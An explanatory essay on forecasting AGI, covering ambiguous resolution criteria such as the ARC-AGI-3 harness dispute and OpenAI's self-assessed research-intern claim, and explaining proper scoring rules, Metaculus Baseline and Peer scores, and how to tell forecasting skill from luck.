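In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that AI had met every criterion except the video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, but the question requires a single system that meets all the criteria. Later models can very likely do all three, but a judge needs a demonstration, or at least a credible statement from a developer.

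This may be why the forecast has hardly moved. In October 2025 the Community Prediction was 17 October 2027, and a year later it was in September 2027. During that year, AI systems went from failing the hardest Olympiad problem to getting perfect scores. Forecasters may now be predicting when someone will choose to test a system on an old video game and in an obsolete chatbot contest, which is weak evidence of when AI will become general.

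Metaculus also has a harder question about the first general AI system. Opening a new question is better than rewriting an old one because it doesn't affect existing forecasts, but the harder question may drift in the same way. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, the price at one point implied a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the question AGI.

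### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A forecasting question can be ambiguous even when it has a number, a deadline and an outside organisation to do the testing. Suppose someone had asked in early 2026, "Will an AI model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year?" This is much more specific than a question about general intelligence, but in September ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, one of at least 90% and one below 90%.

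The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. With it, Astra scored above 96% at every level and reached 99.9% in a run that cost less.

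A judge could defend either answer. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should solve the benchmark with it. The Provider Adapter shows what the model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Someone who only cares whether such AI exists might reasonably prefer the higher score.

Journalists mixed up the two results as well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A judge relying on news coverage could easily have resolved the question to Yes without realising there were two results to choose between.

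The question should have named the harness. A careful writer would have known this by August, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the official harness on 29 July. It would have been harder to foresee in early 2026. A writer can't anticipate every change to a test, but can say in advance what will happen if there is one. For example, the question could specify that the setup that was official on the day it opened will be used.

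### The research intern that OpenAI graded

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met Altman's goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims this "according to our measurements", and defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

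The claim may well be true. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded more often as the year went on, across tasks of several lengths. But it used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurement efforts preliminary. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This fits a definition that includes "human direction", but an outside judge might still have decided that an intern who needs help that often on a day's work isn't ready for tasks lasting several days.

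Like other companies' forecasts about their own systems, this one was partly a plan. OpenAI could put more staff and computing power into the goal if it fell behind, which nobody can do for a prediction about an election. Success is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can carry out its plans than that it can forecast AI progress in general. It is still some evidence of forecasting ability, since companies often miss their own targets.

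OpenAI has a harder goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and has time to handle this one better. It could publish the full definition and choose an outside evaluator now. Outsiders could then make their own forecasts about the goal, and their records would not depend on OpenAI's judgment of its own progress. OpenAI already argues that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards automated research, and that the field needs shared standards of measurement.

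### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Some forecasters give a date for AGI on the assumption that progress continues as fast as technically feasible. Such forecasts are useful because they separate what the technology allows from what governments and companies will choose to do. But if the condition fails, the forecast is void and prediction markets have to refund everyone's stakes. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

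After the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra further. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist then called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Live Science reports that OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

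It seems too strict to say that the two-week pause alone voids every forecast conditional on progress being as fast as feasible. In the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power in the training work it analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total barely changed. A company that cancels a release can also keep using the model internally.

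The condition therefore needs its own criteria, deadline and judge, just as the forecast does. A forecaster might say that the forecast is void only if the three leading companies all stop training their largest models for at least 90 days before 2030. It also helps to ask for a probability that the condition will hold. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 70% chance, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 if it holds and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then

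0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%.

Whatever happens, a judge can now score the 70%, the 51% and one of the two conditional forecasts.

We can't learn how much a slowdown would delay AGI by comparing the 60% with the 30%. Astral Codex Ten makes the general point with elections: if a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it. With AI, companies may be more likely to slow down when their systems are improving alarmingly fast. If so, forecasts conditional on no slowdown will tend to go unscored in the cases where AGI was closest. The scored forecasts will then come mostly from periods of slower progress, and people who expected fast progress will look less accurate than they were.

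## How predictions are scored, on Metaculus and elsewhere

After a question resolves, a scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the outcome. Forecasters who care about their scores will adapt to the rule, and under a badly chosen rule they do best by stating probabilities they don't believe.

### Why the obvious rule fails

The obvious scoring rule, which gives forecasters the probability they put on what happened, is flawed. Under this rule, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the flaw by asking whether a fair die will land on six, which has a one in six chance, or about 17%.

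| Forecast | Score if it lands on six | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 17% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The honest forecaster does worse than the one who says 5%, and someone who said 0% would do better than both, with an average score of 0.83. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by saying 0% if q is below 50% and 100% if q is above 50%. If a platform used this rule for a question about AGI by 2030, it would receive only answers of 0% or 100%, and nobody could tell a person who believes 5% from a person who believes 45%.

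A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the strict version. A rule that gave everyone zero would be proper but not strictly proper, and it would give forecasters no reason to state what they believe.

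The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 60% but says 80% makes their expected score worse by 0.2² = 0.04. The second term is the expected score of a perfectly informed forecaster, which is above zero because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so comparing two people's raw Brier scores means little if they answered different questions.

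The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is again highest at p = q. With the die, the honest forecast of 17% averages −0.45, compared with −0.50 for a forecast of 30% and −0.54 for 5%.

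### What a confident miss costs

The Brier and log rules both reward honesty, but they treat a confident mistake very differently.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

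The Brier score can't get worse than 1, so when an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores barely better than someone who gave it 0.1%. Under the log score, with natural logarithms, the two differ by 2.3 points, and a single forecast of 0% on something that happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities under 10% or over 90%. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this understatement adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected penalty, less than a hundredth of what calling a coin flip 60% adds. Under the log score, it adds about two-thirds as much as the coin-flip error. Someone who cares about rare disasters from AI should prefer the log score, because underestimating such a risk tenfold is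 a serious mistake.

The log score agrees with the earlier method of weighing forecasters A and B by Bayes' rule, because the odds between them after a set of questions depend only on the difference between their total log scores. In the ten-question example, A finished 0.82 ahead, and e^0.82 gives the same odds of 2.3 to 1.

The argument for the Brier score is that questions are messy. People misread resolution criteria, as with the "AI-created song", and judges sometimes make questionable decisions. Under the log score, one such misreading or decision can outweigh dozens of good forecasts.

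### Scoring a date

The most important AGI questions ask when something will happen, and the forecast is a whole distribution over dates. A simple way to score it is to turn it into many yes-or-no questions. For each date t, the forecast implies a probability F(t) that the event will have happened by then. The outcome H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores over all dates:

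CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt.

A lower CRPS is better, and for dates it can be expressed in years. If a forecaster is certain of one date, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the outcome, so it grows with the size of the miss but is never infinite. For example, if one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive at the start of 2030 and it arrives at the start of 2033, their CRPS is 3 years. A second forecaster who spread their probability evenly from 2028 to 2036 would have a CRPS of only about 0.8 years.

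The log score can also handle dates. It depends only on the height of the forecaster's probability curve (the density) at the date the event happened. A person who put nearly all their probability on 2030 therefore gets the same bad score whether AGI arrives in 2033 or 2060. Many Metaculus users found this counterintuitive in a survey.

But the CRPS can score a forecast the same whether the forecaster thought the outcome likely or ruled it out. Suppose someone thinks AGI will arrive either in 2030, if current methods are enough, or in 2055, if they aren't, and gives each a 50% chance. If AGI arrives in 2030, the CRPS is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 years. If it arrives in 2040, which this person had ruled out, the CRPS is also 6.25 years. The log score would correctly penalize the second case much more. Metaculus reports that survey respondents were fairly split between the two approaches, and it kept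 the log score.

### Metaculus's Baseline score

Metaculus calculates two main scores from the log score. The first is the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance. For yes-or-no questions, the formula that Metaculus gives amounts to

Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 50% earns 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would earn +100. Each halving of p costs 100 points, so 25% earns −100 and 12.5% earns −200. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. Someone who believes 80% can therefore expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 ≈ +28 by saying so. If the same person exaggerates to 90%, the expected score falls to +21, and at 99% it is −34.

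Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst score to −897. That still cancels the points from about thirteen correct forecasts made at 80%.

A high Baseline score can reflect good judgment or easy questions, since it is easy to beat chance on many questions about AI. For example, a forecaster who steadily gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release would have earned about +99 with little insight.

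For date questions, Metaculus rescales the question's range so that a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of about 1. The formula is then

Baseline = 100 × (ln d − ln b) / 2,

where d is the density at the actual date. The comparison value b is 1 if the date must fall inside the range, 0.95 if it could fall outside at one end, and 0.9 if it could fall outside at both ends. Metaculus chose to divide by 2 so that scores on these questions would average roughly the same as on yes-or-no questions.

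Suppose a question about the date of AGI covers 2026 to 2046 and also allows for later dates. A forecaster spreads 60% evenly over the four years from 2028 to 2032 and 20% evenly over the next fourteen, and leaves 20% for dates after 2046. The four years are a fifth of the range, so the density there is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If AGI arrives in 2030, the Baseline score is 100 × (ln 3 − ln 0.95) / 2 ≈ +57. If it arrives in 2033 or 2045, the density is 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 and the score is about −60. Metaculus adds a density of 0.01 to every forecast, which changes these numbers slightly and keeps the worst possible score at −230. If AGI arrives after 2046, Metaculus uses only the 20% that the forecaster put beyond the range, as it would for a yes-or-no question about whether the date would fall there.

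### Metaculus's Peer score

The second score, the Peer score, compares forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50%.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +38 | −80 |
| 60% | −5 | +23 |
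| 50% | −33 | +57 |

If the event happens, the three forecasters' log scores are ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The first forecaster is 0.29 ahead of the second and 0.47 ahead of the third. The average lead is 0.38, which is multiplied by 100 to give a score of +38. The scores on a question always add up to zero, because one forecaster's lead over another counts as an equal deficit in the other's score.

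Comparing people in this way keeps the score proper. A forecaster's answer doesn't change other people's log scores, so subtracting them doesn't affect which answer is best. Witkowski and colleagues use the same method, which they trace to a 2004 scoring rule by Kilgour and Gerchak.

The Peer score mostly solves the problem of easy questions. If everyone gives a 1% chance that OpenAI will call GPT-5 AGI, everyone gets zero. The disadvantage is that the score depends on who else took part, so the same forecaster can look excellent against a weak crowd and average among professionals.

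### Time-averaging, and AGI that arrives early

A forecast on Metaculus stays in place until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, and Metaculus averages the forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster misses the first day, says 40% on the second, and raises this to 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The Baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. A missed day scores zero, so a forecaster who expects a positive score gains by starting early.

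The averaging runs from the day the question opens to its planned closing date, even if it resolves sooner. After an early resolution, every remaining day counts as zero. This has a surprising effect on questions about AGI. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive within ten years, and a forecaster says 80% from the first day. AGI arrives after two years. The forecast earned +68 for two years and then zero for eight, so the final score is

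(2 × 68 + 8 × 0) / 10 ≈ +14.

A sceptic who said 20% throughout gets about −26 instead of −132. But if ten years pass without AGI, the first forecaster gets the full −132 and the sceptic the full +68. People who expect AGI soon may feel cheated, because they get only a fifth of the reward when they are right early but the whole penalty when they are wrong.

Without the rule, forecasters would score better by exaggerating. Suppose, for simplicity, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive at the end of the first year and no chance that it will arrive later. What should this person forecast during the first year?

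- With the zeros, the first year is a tenth of the score whatever happens. The Yes case has a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the No case has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The best answer is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%, which is the honest one.
- Without the zeros, the first year would be the whole score if AGI arrived, but still only a tenth if it didn't. The weights would be 0.2 and 0.08, and the best answer would be 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 71%.

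Without the zeros, the forecaster could say 71% for a year and then drop to 0%. If AGI came in that first year, the 71% would count in full, and if it didn't, nine years of correct 0% forecasts would outweigh it. Anyone reading the forecasts in the first year would be badly misled. Metaculus illustrates the same problem with a worker who may lose their job after a performance review this week. Without the zeros, forecasting 99% this week has an expected score of +68, compared with +36 for an honest forecast. With the zeros, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, at +56 compared with +48.

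Each day's weight therefore must not depend on the outcome. Every score on the question shrinks by the same factor, so the forecaster who was right about AGI is not at a disadvantage to the others. But the +14 is not comparable with scores from questions that ran to the end.

The effect is very large for Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, which opened in 2020 and closes in December 2199. If it resolves in November 2030, the median forecast as of October 2026, it will have been open for about ten of its planned 179 years. Taken literally, the rule would reduce an average daily score of +57 to about +3, which is one reason distant questions offer such weak rewards.

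Metaculus similarly groups the questions in its annual rankings by their planned length, and keeps them in their original group even if they resolve early. Its *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No after five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. A week later, five have resolved Yes and the optimist looks very accurate, but the other five won't resolve No until the five years are over.

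Some questions never produce a score. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the question itself is defective. Forecasters who were right about AGI in substance could therefore receive no score if the criteria became unusable before the question could be settled.

### Copying the crowd

People can get respectable scores on Metaculus without knowing anything about a question by copying the Community Prediction. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that, under the Brier score, a person who submits the average of everyone else's forecasts never does worse than the others do on average. The same is true of the log score. If a fourth person joins the three in the table and submits their average of about 63%, that person's Peer score is about +2 if the event happens and +7 if it doesn't.

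The Community Prediction is a median, so it doesn't have this guarantee. Copying the median of 60% would earn about −4 or +16. Copying still earns points over many questions, because the median is less noisy than most individuals and updates more often. One of the two researchers, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median under the scoring system of the time.

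A forecaster who copies the Community Prediction will have a good record on AI questions as long as the crowd is good, so a good score doesn't by itself show independent judgment. Asking the copier about AGI adds nothing to what the Community Prediction already shows. Copying also makes the crowd slower to react to news, because copiers who rarely return leave many old forecasts in the median.

To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens, usually for two or three days and sometimes for weeks in tournaments. Anyone waiting to copy it scores zero until it appears. This loss is tiny on a question that runs for years, so the protection is weakest on the long-running questions about AGI.

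A spot score is a better test. It counts only the forecast in place at one moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction, so nobody has had a chance to copy it. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus uses spot Peer scores to compare professional forecasters with bots. Spot scores also don't favour people who have time to update every day. But they don't show whether a forecaster reacts well to new evidence, which is a large part of forecasting AI over several years.

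### Rankings and prizes

Metaculus has two annual accuracy rankings. Baseline Accuracy is the sum of a person's Baseline scores, so it favours people who answer many questions. Peer Accuracy, which is closer to a measure of skill, is the sum of a person's Peer scores divided by their total coverage. Their coverage of a question is the fraction of the time it was open during which they had a forecast in place.

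Metaculus treats anyone with a total coverage below 30 as if they had 30, so a person who gets +100 on a single question scores only 100 / 30 ≈ +3. When Metaculus tried a plain average, very lucky people with fewer than five questions ranked highest.

Until 2024 the Peer ranking ignored coverage, which discouraged people from joining questions late. For example, if a forecaster averaged +20 on 40 questions with full coverage, then joined another halfway through and was equally accurate from then on, they got +10 for it and their average fell. Dividing the total score by total coverage fixes this, because the new question adds 10 points and only 0.5 to the coverage, so the average stays at +20.

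Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked entrants in tournaments with prize money by the sum of their Peer scores, giving less weight to questions that are closely related to others. Each entrant's share of the prize is proportional to the square of that sum, so someone with 600 points wins four times as much as someone with 300. Entrants with a negative sum get nothing.

In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains the choice of squared Peer scores by testing several prize formulas on past tournaments. The old formula gave the winner 41% of the money on average, while squared Peer scores would have given 21%. Peer scores also aren't inflated by easy questions. Adding five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" raises a Baseline score of 1,200 to 1,700 but leaves a Peer score of 600 unchanged. A good forecaster who joins halfway through gets about half the points and a quarter of the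 prize they would have earned by joining at the start.

Squaring makes the scheme slightly improper. The expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so forecasters gain a little by taking risks. For a strong forecaster with many questions, the variance is so much smaller than the squared expected value that the temptation is negligible. But when a forecaster's expected total is near zero, variance makes up nearly all of the expected square, and exaggerating can help. An earlier version of the Metaculus rules acknowledges this but says the amounts are tiny.

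Winner-take-all contests have a much bigger problem, because they can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two people compete to predict a single event, which one thinks is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first person wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they claim 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The researchers prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed formula can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives an entrant a better chance of winning, though entrants may not like losing to someone with a worse score.

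Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, said he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The title of superforecaster is also a kind of prize, so it too tempts forecasters to submit the predictions most likely to win it, even if those differ from what they believe.

To measure how much a player can gain by distorting forecasts, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with 30 other players and gave one player perfect knowledge of the true probabilities. With only five questions, this player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions. Distortion is therefore a risk in a small AI tournament with a big prize, but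 much less of one in a large tournament.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing their reasoning. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which offered $50,000 in prizes, had to require at least three comments from each participant in its later rounds. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less because it was "better for me not to share". Withholding comments improves the forecaster's rank, but readers see only a probability without the reasons for it.

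### The switch from Metaculus points

Older Metaculus records use points, which Metaculus replaced with Baseline and Peer scores in November 2023. Points combined the ideas behind both scores, adding a comparison with 50% to the result of an imaginary bet against every other forecaster. Both parts counted for more on questions with more forecasters. The weight on the comparison with 50% was 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30), where N is the number of forecasters, so it grew from 45 on a question nobody else had answered to about 135 on one with 1,900 forecasters.

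The points were proper but hard to interpret, because a large total could come from accuracy, years of activity or a preference for popular questions. A forecaster described as "top 50 on Metaculus" before the change had earned that rank partly by answering many questions, so Peer Accuracy is better evidence of how good their forecasts were. Metaculus also calculated the new rankings for earlier years, so the old and new rankings can be compared.

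Tournaments before 2024 mostly used the Relative score, which compared each person with the community median. The median was so hard to beat that most people had negative scores, which many found demoralising. Peer scores on a question average exactly zero across all participants, so many people have positive ones. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea.

### Good Judgment Open

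Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses Brier scores. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so scores run from 0 to 2. A 70% forecast of something that happens gets 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, rather than the 0.09 it would get if only the error for Yes were counted, and always saying 50% gets 0.5. People who compare Brier scores from different platforms without checking which method each uses can be wrong by a factor of two.

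The site ranks people by their relative Brier score. It takes a person's average daily Brier score, subtracts the crowd's median score for the same days, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the person had a forecast in place. Suppose someone says 70% for half the time a question is open, the median forecaster says 60%, and the event happens at the planned end. The relative score is (0.18 − 0.32) × 0.5 = −0.07, and a negative score means the person beat the crowd. A skipped question scores zero. The site adds these scores up across a set of questions, so it rewards people for beating the crowd early and on many questions.

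When answers have a natural order, such as a series of date ranges, GJ Open uses a special scoring rule that gives credit for near misses. It therefore penalizes forecasters less than Metaculus does when they get the date of an AI milestone slightly wrong.

But the ranking isn't proper when a question can resolve early. If a question planned for 100 days resolves after ten, someone who was active for those ten days counts as having taken part for the whole time. Sempere and Lawsen work through a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. The best opening forecast is

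0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%.

This is the same calculation as for the ten-year AGI question without the zeros. The distortion gets worse as the early window gets shorter. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the formula gives about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, apparently because 1 went into the formula in place of 1%.)

Questions about AGI are open to this problem because they can resolve Yes on any day but can only resolve No at the end. It is less clear how much forecasters exploit this. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability was too high at the start. They don't think forecasters did this consciously, and the probability on a single question could have been too high for other reasons. Still, forecasters who learn from their scores could learn to start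 too high without seeing the formula.

Forecasters can also improve their average Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Someone whose average is 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Decision-makers usually need the most help with these uncertain questions. Adding up relative scores, as GJ Open does in its rankings, removes most of the incentive to avoid them.

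Under any relative scoring rule, a forecaster can raise their own score by adding weak opponents. Suppose the first of the three people who said 80%, 60% and 50% secretly opens two more Metaculus accounts, one saying 0.1% and the other 99.9%. Whatever happens, one of those accounts will be badly wrong. The first forecaster's Peer score rises from +38 to about +181 if the event happens, and from −80 to about +52 if it doesn't. The other two people's scores rise as well, so the trick works best on questions that few rivals have answered. No change to the forecaster's own part of the formula would prevent this, so platforms have to find and remove duplicate accounts.

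### Profit on a prediction market

A trader's score on a prediction market is their profit, and traders don't state a probability. A trader who believes AGI has probability q of arriving by 2030 expects to make q − 0.60 dollars on a share that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it does. Traders who put the probability at 65% and at 95% will both buy, and only the size of their purchases hints at the difference.

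A trader's profit carries the same information as a log score if the trader sizes bets by the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who thinks an event has an 80% chance would stake half their money at a price of 60 cents. Their money would then be multiplied by 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 if the event happens and by 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule would use the same ratios to compare the trader with the market, and their logarithms are the differences between the trader's log score and the market's.

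Few traders bet this way on every question, so profit usually reflects other things too. A rich trader can make more than a poor one with the same beliefs. Markets do reward traders for finding prices that are wrong, but a trader who copies the market price earns nothing. Unlike Metaculus, markets don't require anyone to keep updating a forecast.

Traders can also make money without being right about the event. Someone might buy "AGI by 2030" at 20 cents because they expect excitement about a new model, then sell at 40 cents after the launch, doubling their money whether or not AGI arrives by 2030. Their profit is evidence that they can predict other traders, and perhaps the news, but only weak evidence that they can predict AGI.

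A dishonest trader can move the price by spreading false information. In 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. Sempere and Lawsen quote a FiveThirtyEight article in which the political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the pollsters mainly wanted to make mischief, and secondarily to profit from the price change. Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. Anyone who bought at 63 cents and sold at 70 would have made 11% in a day, and that profit would look the same on a leaderboard as profit from a good forecast.

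## Telling skill from luck in a record

A forecaster's score depends on skill, on which questions they answered, and on how a limited number of uncertain events happened to turn out. Anyone who wants to give extra weight to a high scorer's view of AGI first has to work out how much of the score comes from skill.

### Calibration and discrimination

A skilled forecaster has good calibration and good discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

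A standard formula splits the Brier score into these parts. Suppose someone makes N forecasts and uses only a few different probabilities. They say pₖ on nₖ questions, and a fraction oₖ of those events happen. Across all N questions, a fraction o of the events happen. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which has a minus sign because it improves the score. The third doesn't depend on the forecaster and equals the score of someone who forecasts o every time.

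Suppose 30 of 100 questions about AI resolve to Yes. One forecaster says 30% on all of them. Another says 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 resolve to Yes, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. A third, overconfident forecaster splits the questions the same way but says 90% instead of 60%.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
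| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.186 |

The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers tell which events to expect. Anyone who knew how often such questions resolve to Yes could have made the same forecasts. The overconfident forecaster is more accurate and more useful. A reader who knows that forecaster's record can treat each 90% as 60%, but no such correction would make the constant 30% informative.

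Calibration is also hard to measure from a short record. If a perfectly calibrated person says 70% on ten questions, luck alone will give them an average calibration error of 0.021 (0.7 × 0.3 / 10). That is more than half the overconfident forecaster's penalty in the example.

Discrimination seems to matter more than calibration in practice. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, analysed 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. Discrimination on one half had a correlation of 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for good calibration. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.) Most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so the best stood out mainly through discrimination.

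### Easy questions and hard questions

By the earlier Brier score formula, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says p expects a score of p(1 − p), which gets worse as p approaches 50%. Suppose one forecaster answers only questions with a true probability of 40%, and always says 40%. Their expected score is 0.24, and nobody could expect to do better on those questions. Another forecaster answers only questions with a true probability of 5%, and always says 20%. They overestimate every probability fourfold, but their expected score is 0.07 (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15²). A ranking by raw Brier scores would put the worse forecaster far ahead.

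Comparing two people only on questions they have both answered avoids this, but when there are too few of these, researchers often standardise the scores. They take a forecaster's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Someone who scores 0.15 when the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets −1, one standard deviation better than average. But when nearly everyone agrees on a question, the standard deviation is tiny, so a trivial disagreement can count as much as a big one on another question.

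Item response theory, a more elaborate method from educational testing, estimates each person's skill together with how much each question reveals about skill, since an easy question can't separate a good forecaster from an excellent one. It works best when most people have answered most of the questions. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, its skill estimates were very consistent between the two halves (a correlation of 0.89) but correlated at only 0.30 with standardised Brier scores. Two reasonable ways of allowing for difficulty can therefore rank the same people quite differently.

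### How many questions a record needs

In the earlier example, forecaster A always says 70% and forecaster B always says 50% about events that happen 70% of the time. B's Brier score is 0.25 on every question. A's is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.21, so A is better by an average of 0.04 per question.

On any single question, though, A does better than B by 0.16 or worse by 0.24, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.18. Averaging over n independent questions reduces this to 0.18/√n, which is called the standard error. By a common rule of thumb, a lead is convincing once it is at least two standard errors. A's expected lead reaches that point when

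0.04 = 2 × 0.183 / √n, so n ≈ 84.

After ten questions, A is ahead only about 65% of the time. After 84, there is still a 2% chance that A is behind, and only about an even chance that the measured lead is at least two standard errors. A and B would have to answer about 170 questions to have an 80% chance of such a lead.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule gave odds of 27 to 1 in A's favour after only 40 questions because it assumed that either A or B had exactly the right probability. Here, the outsider also considers other possibilities, for example that the events really happen 60% of the time and A and B are equally good. It takes more questions to rule that out.

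If A's probability q is exactly right and B's is wrong by d, the number of questions is

n = 16q(1 − q) / d².

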